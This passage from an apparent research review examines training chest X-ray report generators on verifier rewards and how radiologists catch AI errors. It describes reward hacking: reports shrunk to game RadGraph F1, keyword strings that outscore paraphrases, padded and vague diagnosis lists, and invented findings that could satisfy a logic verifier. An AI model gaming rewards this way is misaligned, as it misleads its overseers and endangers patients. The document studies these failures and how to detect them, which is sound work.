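About 34% of such pairs are usable, and 34% of the usable ones carry a backwards label. Per 100 pairs, correct labels outnumber backwards ones by 11. This surplus always equals the gap between the two acceptance rates, because for rates $a$ and $b$

$$a(1-b) - (1-a)b = a - b$$

If the errors are random, they slow training but don't reverse it. Let $m$ be the scaled gap inside the DPO loss, counted as positive when it favours the right answer. The average loss over the usable pairs is

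$$-0.66\log\sigma(m) - 0.34\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest at $\sigma(m) = 0.66$. At the start, the labels pull the model towards the right answer with 32% of the force of perfect labels (0.66 − 0.34). With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss reaches its minimum only once training has multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 760. A poor verifier can therefore teach a lot if there are enough pairs. By the same sums, MirageCheck's average rates (62% and 39.5%) would make 53% of pairs usable, with 29% of them backwards, and would double the surplus to about 22 per 100.

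But the verifier's errors may depend on what the wrong answer says. If it accepts one kind of wrong answer 95% of the time, the surplus for that kind is 84 − 95 = −11 per 100, and training on more pairs makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer. The average acceptance rate for wrong answers can still be 73% if such answers are rare.

### Why further training can undo the gain

Training on a score shifts probability towards high-scoring outputs. A simple model of this multiplies each output's starting probability $p_0(y)$ by an exponential of its score $s(y)$:

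$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{\lambda s(y')}}$$

The derivation of DPO rests on the same formula, with the reward as the score and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. A larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation and a weaker tie to the frozen copy. Let $a(y)$ be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Differentiating the average accuracy with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[a] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[a s] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[a]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[s] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(a, s)$$

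Applying the same steps to the score gives its variance. Variance is never negative, so the average score never falls, whatever happens to accuracy. Accuracy rises only while correct outputs score above the current average.

A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 41% of a model's outputs are right and score 0.84, and 58% are wrong and score 0.73. The remaining 1% are wrong in a way the verifier can't detect, and they score 1.0.

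| λ | Right | Ordinary wrong | Undetected wrong | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 63% | 30% | 8% | 0.82 |
| 15 | 65% | 18% | 17% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 57% | 9% | 34% | 0.88 |
| 40 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.99 |

Accuracy peaks at about 65%, near $\lambda = 13.7$, as the mean score passes 0.84. Beyond that point, right outputs score below the mean and lose probability. Nothing in the curve of the mean score marks the peak. Without the undetected 1%, accuracy would climb towards 100%, even though the verifier gives ordinary wrong outputs 0.73. An audit before training would almost certainly miss this 1%, because the average score of all wrong outputs is still 0.73. By $\lambda = 20$, that average has risen to 0.94, higher than the score of a right output.

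Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) documented this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell. This overoptimisation was less severe when the smaller models had more parameters or more training data. Penalising drift from the starting model did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given amount of drift, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. The exponential model behaves the same way, since changing $\beta$ only moves the stopping point along one curve.

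Training on reports depends on the covariance between the verifier's score and accuracy among outputs for the same film, because GRPO and preference pairs compare only those outputs. A verifier that accepted every answer to easy questions and rejected every answer to hard ones would do well in an audit that pooled the questions, but it would provide no training signal. Jin and colleagues' rates of 84% and 73% pool different questions, so the signal within one question could be weaker.

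### What different rewards did to chest X-ray reports

Training one model on several rewards shows which scores rise along with accuracy. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* with RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter chest X-ray model that writes findings from a single frontal film. They ran GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight reports per film. Besides BERTScore and RadGraph F1, they tried GLEU, another measure of wording, and RadCliQ, which is partly calculated from BERTScore and RadGraph F1.

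| Reward | CheXbert F1 (pooled) | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

When RadGraph F1 was the reward, reports shrank to less than half their length and every other measure got worse. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task better. Surprisingly, this reward also raised RadGraph F1 the least, by 1.1 points compared with 5 to 7 for the other rewards. This may be partly because the reward used the "complete" variant of the measure and the test used the "partial" one, so the gain on the "complete" variant could have been larger.

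The RadCliQ result is more encouraging because GREEN, which isn't part of RadCliQ, rose even though the reports became shorter. The padding that Hein and colleagues found in *CheXalign* therefore can't explain the rise. Gundersen and colleagues warn that length may account for some of the slightly higher GREEN scores with BERTScore and GLEU.

Comparing models by RadCliQ can still be misleading. Gundersen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL, a general model with no such fine-tuning on chest films, with the RadCliQ reward and compared it with RadVLM before any reinforcement learning. The general model scored better on RadCliQ (1.05 against 1.14, where lower is better) and RadGraph F1 (22.5 against 19.0), but worse on GREEN (25.8 against 29.1) and on CheXbert F1 with all 14 labels weighted equally (22.3 against 30.5). With this reward, the general model learned to match the reference reports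 better than it learned to find the less common conditions.

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) illustrates why RadGraph F1, a measure built on clinical content, can be a poor reward. The reference report in its example describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart and intact bones. A sensible paraphrase gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.50, while a string of repeated keywords, beginning "lungs lungs clear clear", gets 0.75. BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, scores the paraphrase higher, at 0.167 against 0.029 for the string. The paper presents the string as an illustration and doesn't say that a trained model wrote it. This failure also differs from RadVLM's very short reports.

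Guo, Tahir and Wang got a quite different result from RadVLM's when they tested the RadGraph reward. It raised the F1 for disease labels slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480, while using BLEU-4 as the reward raised it to 0.506. Their penalty for drifting from the reference model was 0.05 to 0.12, compared with 0.01 for RadVLM. The larger penalty may have kept their model from producing degenerate reports, but this is only a guess, because the base models, training sets and procedures also differed.

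They also measured something close to the covariance in the derivation above. For groups of four reports on the same film, they checked whether BLEU-4 and label F1 agreed on which reports were better than the group's average. The two agreed for 75.6% of reports before training and 80.5% after. The chance that both ranked the same report first rose from 61.9% to 78.2%. BLEU-4, a simple wording score, therefore tended to favor reports with higher label F1, and training didn't weaken this tendency. However, label F1 is also computed against the reference report, so the agreement is between two ways of matching the same text.

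### Rewarding the labels directly

If the aim is correct diagnoses, the obvious reward is agreement on diagnostic labels. Guo, Tahir and Wang found that this reward varied too much within a group and made training collapse early every time. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, made it work, with eight reports per group instead of four and larger batches. They compared it with rewards that also counted wording, measured by BLEU-2:

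| Reward | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of reports only) | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Label F1 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Label F1 and wording together | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Label F1 first, wording added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training with only the label reward halved the overlap with radiologists' wording. Adding the wording reward in a later phase restored the overlap without reducing label accuracy. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the rewards from the start necessarily lowers accuracy, but their evidence is a difference of 0.004 to 0.006 in F1, which could be due to chance.

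The rise from 0.385 to 0.516 is large, but CheXbert is on both sides of it. In the full method, called DEER, CheXbert supplies the reward, helps choose the training films, determines which words get extra weight and then scores the test. Two other measures allow a check:

| Training (share of films used) | CheXbert F1 | CheXbert precision | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO (20%) | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
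| DEER (20%) | 0.516 | 0.493 | 0.258 | 0.231 |
| DEER's word weighting (100%) | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Compared with plain GRPO on the same amount of data, DEER raised the trained score and lowered both other scores. Precision also fell, so a larger share of the positive labels in its reports was wrong. Lu and colleagues say that training on all the films brings no further gain in clinical accuracy, since CheXbert F1 stays at 0.516, but GREEN is a fifth higher. GREEN is the better guide here because it followed radiologists' judgements fairly well in Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, while CheXbert agreement didn't. However, the differences between the two versions trained on 20% of the films are modest, and Lu and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

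### Padded and vague diagnoses

Models can also exploit a verifier that reads lists of diagnoses. The clearest description is of a text-only pathology system. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 cases. The model used the clinical history and a description of the tissue to list possible diagnoses and request further tests. A larger language model decided whether the list contained the right diagnosis.

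Models raised the reward by appending rare diseases to every list, in case one was right, and by writing broad diagnoses that the verifier counted as matching many diseases. A model that writes chest X-ray reports could do the same by ending every impression with "infection or malignancy cannot be excluded".

Hua and colleagues responded with a reward that depends on rank. If the right diagnosis is at position $i$ in a list of length $n$, the reward is

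$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it is zero if the right diagnosis is missing. The parameter $\tau$ controls how much a long list costs. With $\tau = 0.8$, a right diagnosis in first place earns 0.73 in a list of three and 0.71 in a list of ten, so padding costs almost nothing. With $\tau = 1.5$, the figures are 0.56 and 0.49. Their experiments match this:

| Reward for the right diagnosis | Average list length | Right diagnosis on the first list | Right final diagnosis |
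|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if listed, 0 if not | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| Rank-based, τ = 0.8 | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| Rank-based, τ = 1.5 | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| Rank-based, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 once test results arrive | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

The prompt allowed at most ten diagnoses, and with the simplest reward the model listed nearly that many. With the combined setting, it listed two fewer and still found more of the correct diagnoses.

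A long list of possible diagnoses can still make a model look more accurate than it is. The trained model included the right diagnosis in its first list about as often as QwQ-32B, a larger general reasoning model (64.8% against 63.6%). When both had to name one final diagnosis, the trained model was right 38.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.2%. In a human expert's review of 50 cases, the trained model again scored slightly higher on the lists (68% against 64%) and lower on the final diagnosis (34% against 46%).

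Hua and colleagues penalised vague diagnoses using the wrong alternatives that doctors had considered in the original case. The model loses points if its diagnosis also matches most of these, because it is then too broad to be useful. The idea would also apply to radiology, where a phrase such as "abnormal opacity" fits pneumonia, atelectasis and a tumour equally well. But only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of alternatives, and the ablation study doesn't measure how much the penalty helps because it never removes it.

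### Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

A reward for the final answer alone also reinforces any faulty reasoning that happens to reach it. The lucky pneumonia diagnosis would earn full marks. Liang, An and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO-v2*, therefore added a reward for the steps. The model writes its reasoning before the answer, and a program extracts the entities (such as body parts, disorders and descriptive words) and three kinds of link, "located at", "suggestive of" and "modify". The reward is

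$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,\frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E \cup E^*|} + 0.5\,\frac{|K \cap K^*|}{|K \cup K^*|}$$

where $E$ and $K$ are the entities and links in the model's reasoning, and $E^*$ and $K^*$ are those in a reference explanation.

Suppose the reference explanation is that a blunted angle suggests an effusion, and the model writes that the angle is sharp, so there is no effusion. The entity sets are {angle, blunted, effusion} and {angle, sharp, effusion}. They share two of four distinct members, so the model's statement gets half the entity credit even though it contradicts the reference. None of the links match, so the link reward is zero. As described, the entity types don't mark whether a disorder is present or absent, so the links and the answer have to capture that difference. Invented signs lower both scores because they enlarge the combined sets without adding a match, which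 is an advantage over a check that uses only the model's own text.

Accuracy on chest X-ray questions rose from 75.17% after ordinary fine-tuning to 86.00% after GRPO with 5,000 examples. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 600 questions, 378 of them yes-or-no and 222 open. If so, the model gained 56 right answers on the yes-or-no questions and only 9 on the open ones, where guessing helps less. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward for steps, the reward for right answers, or the extra training.

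GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations after being given the question, the answer and the radiologist's report, and was told to write as if it were analysing the image. The explanations are therefore plausible justifications of a known answer. Training a model to match them makes its reasoning easier to check, but the model can learn which signs usually accompany each answer and list them without finding any in the image.

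### How a model could satisfy a logic verifier

No known study has trained a radiology model on a logic solver's verdicts, so what follows is an argument, not an experimental result. The example uses a healthy patient's film, the four simple rules from earlier (for cardiomegaly, effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax) and the same scoring as before (plus one for each supported diagnosis, minus one for each unsupported or missed one).

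| Report on the healthy film | Score | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal findings, no diagnosis | 0 | Yes |
| Blank | 0 | It describes nothing |
| Invented blunted angle, effusion | +1 | No |
| Four invented signs, the four matching diagnoses | +4 | No |
| "Lungs are clear", "consolidation at the right base", all four diagnoses | +4 | No |

The last row shows the loophole for contradictory findings described earlier. One extra call to the solver would close that loophole but wouldn't stop the invented signs.

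If the rules hold for this patient, true findings entail only true diagnoses. The patient has none, so a report can score above zero only by including a false finding. Among reports on this film that contain no unsupported or missed diagnoses, the covariance between accuracy and score is therefore zero or negative from the start, and there is no early improvement as in the invented case above. Films that show disease have the opposite effect, because an accurate report on them can earn points with true findings. Which effect is larger depends on the mix of films and on how well the model already reads them. Healthy films can easily outnumber the rest. In the collection that CheXPoT was tested on, the labeller marked about 77% of the radiologists' reports "no finding".

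Deducting for errors without awarding points for supported diagnoses removes the incentive to invent signs, but it makes reporting nothing the safest policy. The penalty for missed diagnoses doesn't help, because the solver only looks for diagnoses that follow from the findings the model wrote, so a model that writes no findings avoids the penalty. The rule in *RadHiera* has the same gap. An impression without positive labels passes automatically, so other parts of the training have to keep the model from omitting them.

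Gundersen and colleagues prevented a similar problem. Their reward was the negative of RadCliQ, which is often below zero, so the usual reward of zero for a missing answer would have been higher than the reward for many real reports. They gave missing answers a reward of −3 instead.

The obvious fix is to reward a diagnosis only if a separate check confirms its findings on the film. Invented findings would then earn a reward only if the check wrongly accepted them, so whether the training helped would depend on how often it made that mistake.

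### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Testing with a separate measure has the best support, because it repeatedly showed that the trained score exaggerated gains, as GREEN did for DEER. In Liu and colleagues' work on hospital summaries, the relative improvement was about half as large when scored by GPT-4o as when scored by the training verifier. The separate measure should not share components with the reward. RadCliQ, the reward Gundersen and colleagues used, contains RadGraph F1, BERTScore and a CheXbert comparison, so four of the six other scores they report partly repeat it. GREEN is not part of RadCliQ, but it depends on the same reference reports and is still affected by their omissions.

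Length is easy to measure, and checking it would have flagged both RadVLM's very short reports and *CheXalign*'s very long ones. But a report of normal length can still be unsound. The string of keywords in the *REVA-PO* example has 24 words and its reference has 22, so a length penalty would barely change its score. Only Liu and colleagues' text-only experiment directly supports coverage controls, which compare reports that make a similar number of claims.

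The evidence for mixing clinical and wording measures in a reward is limited. RadCliQ, which mixes them, did far better than RadGraph F1 alone, but so did BERTScore and GLEU, which do not. How the measures are combined also matters. With a plain average of RadGraph F1 and BLEU-4, the keyword string still scores higher than the paraphrase, 0.39 to 0.33. Taking the square root of their product reverses the order, 0.15 to 0.29, because one very low score pulls down the whole reward. No one appears to have tested this choice on radiology reports.

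The case for stopping early and limiting drift rests partly on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work outside medicine and partly on *REVA-PO*. Every three passes through the training data, *REVA-PO* resets the model to the version with the best validation score and measures drift from there. Without these resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps, and label F1 ended at 0.481 instead of 0.506. Without any penalty for drift, F1 ended at 0.463, below the 0.474 from before reinforcement learning. The reward also fell towards zero in that run, so the failure was easy to notice. Over-optimisation is harder to catch because the reward keeps rising. Choosing the version with the best validation score therefore guards against over-optimisation only if that score measures something the reward doesn't. In *REVA-PO*, the score consists mostly of wording measures, including the reward.

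The reward comparisons for RadVLM, *REVA-PO* and DEER all rely on automatic scores. A radiologist who reads the trained model's reports beside the films, without knowing which training produced them, can catch errors that the verifier misses. In the invented case, such a review would be more likely to encounter the undetected flaw after training than before, even with fewer outputs. A sample of 100 outputs from the untrained model would contain at least one with the flaw 63% of the time. At $\lambda = 20$, training has made the flaw so common that ten outputs would contain one 98% of the time.

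## What radiologists find in AI-drafted reports

A radiologist who compares a draft with the image can judge whether the image shows what the draft describes, which automatic scores only estimate. Radiologists can still be wrong about the patient, for example by missing a pneumonia behind the heart, but their judgement is the closest available check. Reviews of unedited drafts measure the rate of errors that reach a reader, while reviews of reports that a colleague has already corrected and signed measure the rate of errors that remain. Neither rate shows how long the corrections took.

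### Errors in untouched drafts

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested MAIRA-X, a report generator they had trained on about 2.4 million chest X-ray studies from the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists reviewed 600 studies, half of which matched the usual clinical mix and half of which all showed lines or tubes. Three radiologists read each study's original report and MAIRA-X draft without knowing which was which. After exclusions for missing or invalid reviews, 561 studies remained. A critical error was one that might affect the patient's care or require a call to the treating doctor.

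| | Original reports | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Acceptable without changes | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence that needed correcting | 11.0% | 12.3% |

The drafts did worse mainly because they left more out. Unsupported conclusions would fall in the last row, where the two kinds of report differ little. But that row also includes missing details and wrongly placed tubes, so the study gives no separate rate for invented findings.

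The three readers seldom flagged the same errors. Over 80% of the flagged errors were flagged by only one reader, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to differences in reporting preferences and in what each reader counts as an error. The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case in which anyone had flagged a critical error, and decided by majority vote. This lowered the critical error rate to 1.2% for the original reports and 3.1% for the drafts. Removing the disputed errors barely changed the gap in percentage points, but it raised the ratio of the drafts' rate to the originals' from 1.5 to about 2.5.

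How much annotators agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. The two radiologists who checked the BRACE labels nearly always agreed, but they only had to decide whether a text states a finding. In a study by Kim and colleagues, seven medically trained annotators marked hallucinations in language models' answers about 20 published cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the annotators' average overlap was only 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for its risk.

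*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* cites a much higher error rate from an earlier study. In 22.8% of inpatient and outpatient cases, radiologists found clinically significant errors only in the AI draft. This doesn't mean that 22.8% of drafts had such errors, because the figure leaves out cases in which the radiologist's report had one too. Nor is it the difference between AI and radiologists, which is

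$$P(\text{draft wrong}) - P(\text{human report wrong}) = P(\text{only draft wrong}) - P(\text{only human report wrong})$$

If the human report alone was wrong in another 10% of cases, the drafts' error rate would be 12.8 points higher than the radiologists'. The 22.8% also isn't directly comparable to MAIRA-X's 4.6%, which counts every draft with a critical error, even when the original report had one too.

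The human reports in such comparisons vary in quality for reasons unrelated to AI. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* used routine reports from an emergency department in Korea. A national strike of medical students, residents and fellows had increased the radiologists' workload, which may have made their reports worse than usual. Some radiologists may also have seen a later CT scan before finalising their reports, which would make the reports look better. One assessor consistently gave MedGemma's reports lower marks for clarity because of their list-like style.

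### Whether radiologists notice a false statement

The readers in Sharma and colleagues' study were looking for errors. A radiologist with a long queue of films and a fluent draft may look less carefully, but the study didn't test this. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which radiologists copy a draft into their own reporting system, which takes about three seconds, and then edit it, so a false sentence stays in the report unless someone removes it.

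The clearest warning comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In the study, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with an AI-suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

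The mammography figures are good evidence that wrong advice can sway experts, but they don't measure how often radiologists would miss an invented effusion, because checking a drafted report differs from judging a suggested category. A sentence such as "the right costophrenic angle is blunted" gives the reader a place to look, which a category doesn't, but a full draft also contains many more statements to check.

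Labelling a draft as AI-written may not help much. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made readers significantly less accurate whichever label it had. Wrong prompts from older computer-aided detection systems could also make readers miss cancers that they had read correctly unaided.

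*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a 2024 pilot study, used planted errors in whole reports. Three radiologists edited either a standard template or a draft that GPT-4 had written to simulate a report generator's output. The researchers put one to three errors into the drafts for half the cases. Planting errors lets researchers count how many false statements survive editing without needing a panel to agree on which statements are false. But three readers are too few for a reliable rate, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. The BRACE verifiers, for example, accepted more false statements from real report generators than from reports with inserted errors.

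Radiologists don't log every inserted error even when they have the correct text to compare against. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 300 altered versions of 100 CT reports, each with up to seven inserted errors. Two of four radiologists compared each version with the original, without knowing what had changed. On average, the number of errors they logged was 70–84% of the number inserted. Some of the logged errors may not have been inserted ones, so the share they caught could be lower.

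### What users report

Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people online about hallucinations from September to December 2024, and 70 gave complete responses. Only 23 of the 75 were physicians, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a clinician survey. Another 29 were medical researchers, and 15 were data scientists or analysts.

Thirty-seven respondents had encountered hallucinations. Literature reviews were the task they mentioned most often (38 mentions), and patient diagnosis had 15. Fifty-one respondents checked other sources, which was the most common response. Of the 59 who rated the effect of hallucinations on their work, seven called it high or very high.

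The survey covered general tools such as ChatGPT, not radiology drafts, and its sample was too small and mixed to represent doctors, let alone radiologists. Even a larger survey of radiologists would miss the hallucinations that nobody noticed, which matter most for patient safety.

### Errors in signed reports, and time saved

Aidoc, which sells AI systems to hospitals, has released results for reports that radiologists completed with its drafting system, First Read. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the preliminary study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent subspecialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones a colleague had written with First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system in which radiologists record whether they agree with another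 radiologist's reading.

| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: discrepancies likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancies likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |

For chest X-rays, this amounts to 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 reports. The result is encouraging because it covers reports that a radiologist has reviewed, which affect patients more directly than raw drafts do.

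But the rates that Aidoc released combine missed findings with invented ones, so the total could fall even if unsupported conclusions increased. For example, the 48 discrepancies per 1,000 chest X-rays without First Read could have been 40 missed findings and 8 invented ones, and the 33 with it could have been 18 missed and 15 invented. Invented findings would then have nearly doubled while the total fell by almost a third.

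A search in December 2026 found no full report of the study, so it is unclear who funded it, whether it counted invented findings separately, and why some cases were read with First Read and others without it. If radiologists used the system more often on easier cases, that alone could lower the discrepancy rate. Reviewers who start from a finished report may also tend to agree with it, as readers of AI suggestions do.

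First Read is still investigational. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted First Read Breakthrough Device Designation for drafting chest X-ray reports. This status can speed up review but isn't approval.

The best-known figures on time come from Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, which used AI drafts for X-rays in live practice. *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025) reports an average gain of 15.5% in documentation efficiency, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Samir Abboud of Northwestern said his own group's efficiency had doubled, so impressions of speed can differ a lot from the measured average.

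AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports a net saving of over 63 hours, which reduced the work from about 79 radiologist shifts to 67. This net figure doesn't show how much time radiologists spent correcting false statements. The study didn't assign cases at random, and its authors call for further experiments. In a separate task, the model screened 97,651 studies for unexpected, clinically significant pneumothoraces. Its sensitivity was 72.7%, so it missed more than a quarter of these pneumothoraces.

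Studies need to measure time and accuracy together, because a radiologist would save the most time by accepting every draft unread and might save none if they checked every sentence against the image.

### How closely automatic scores follow radiologists' counts

Early automatic scores were poor substitutes for expert readers. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* reports that, compared with six radiologists, the scores misinterpreted some clinical errors in AI reports and missed others. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, GREEN scores agreed fairly well with radiologists' judgements, but scores based on CheXbert labels did not.

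Corbière and colleagues designed RadMatch to be easier to audit. It compares a draft with a reference report in three steps. First, a language model splits both texts into individual findings and grades each by urgency. It then matches findings that concern the same thing, even if one report affirms what the other denies. Finally, fixed rules and the language model grade the differences. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors.

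In the paper's example, the doctor ordered a scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. The reference report states that there is no embolism and describes moderate pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). The draft doesn't mention embolism, states that there is no oedema and adds pneumonia. RadMatch counts three significant errors. The missing "no pulmonary embolism" is one of them because it answers the question that prompted the scan. GREEN's six error types don't give this weight to a negative finding.

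Researchers validate scores of this kind by checking whether the scores rank reports in the same order as radiologists' error counts. RadMatch agreed with radiologists more closely than earlier published metrics did on three chest X-ray benchmarks and on the new set of altered CT reports. On the significant errors in the CT set, it agreed with radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other. Radiologists who audited its results on 60 studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted.

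Those are strong results, but matching the agreement between two radiologists is a modest standard when radiologists differ as much as those in Sharma and colleagues' study. The radiologists who read the CT set also rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant, although the language model had been told to insert only significant ones. They compared texts without seeing the images, so close agreement with them doesn't solve the problem of omissions in the reference. RadMatch explicitly treats an abnormality that a report doesn't mention as absent.

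Corbière and colleagues also scored 13 CT and 10 chest X-ray models against a template that describes every scan as normal. The template ignores the image, so it misses every abnormality but adds no false findings. Several chest X-ray models did better than the template, but most CT models made a larger number of significant errors because they added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported. For a scan with five significant abnormalities, the template makes five errors, while a draft that reports two correctly, misses three and invents three others makes six. Some of the "invented" findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out, so the comparison may overstate the models' errors. Even so, a radiologist might have less to correct by starting from the template.

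### Before and after training on a verifier

Readers compared MAIRA-X's reports with radiologists' reports, not with those from an earlier version of the model. Sharma and colleagues mention reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only as a possible next step. The study therefore can't show whether such training reduces the errors that radiologists find.

None of the three closest studies had a blinded panel of radiologists judge the same image model before and after verifier-driven training. Hein and colleagues trained on verifier-ranked reports, but only one radiologist checked a handful of them. Samokhin and colleagues trained without a verifier. Liu and colleagues combined verifier-ranked training with blinded readers, but they studied text-only summaries, and their readers were not practising clinicians.

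Such a study would need to be large if the model were already good. A panel would need about 2,200 reports from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in critical errors from 4.6% to 3.0%, the gap between MAIRA-X and the original reports. That assumes one reading per report and different films for each version; using the same films for both could reduce the number. The panel would also have to count invented and missed findings separately, because training can reduce one while increasing the other. With PU-DPO, LLaVA-Rad missed fewer findings but raised more false alarms, which a single error count could have hidden.
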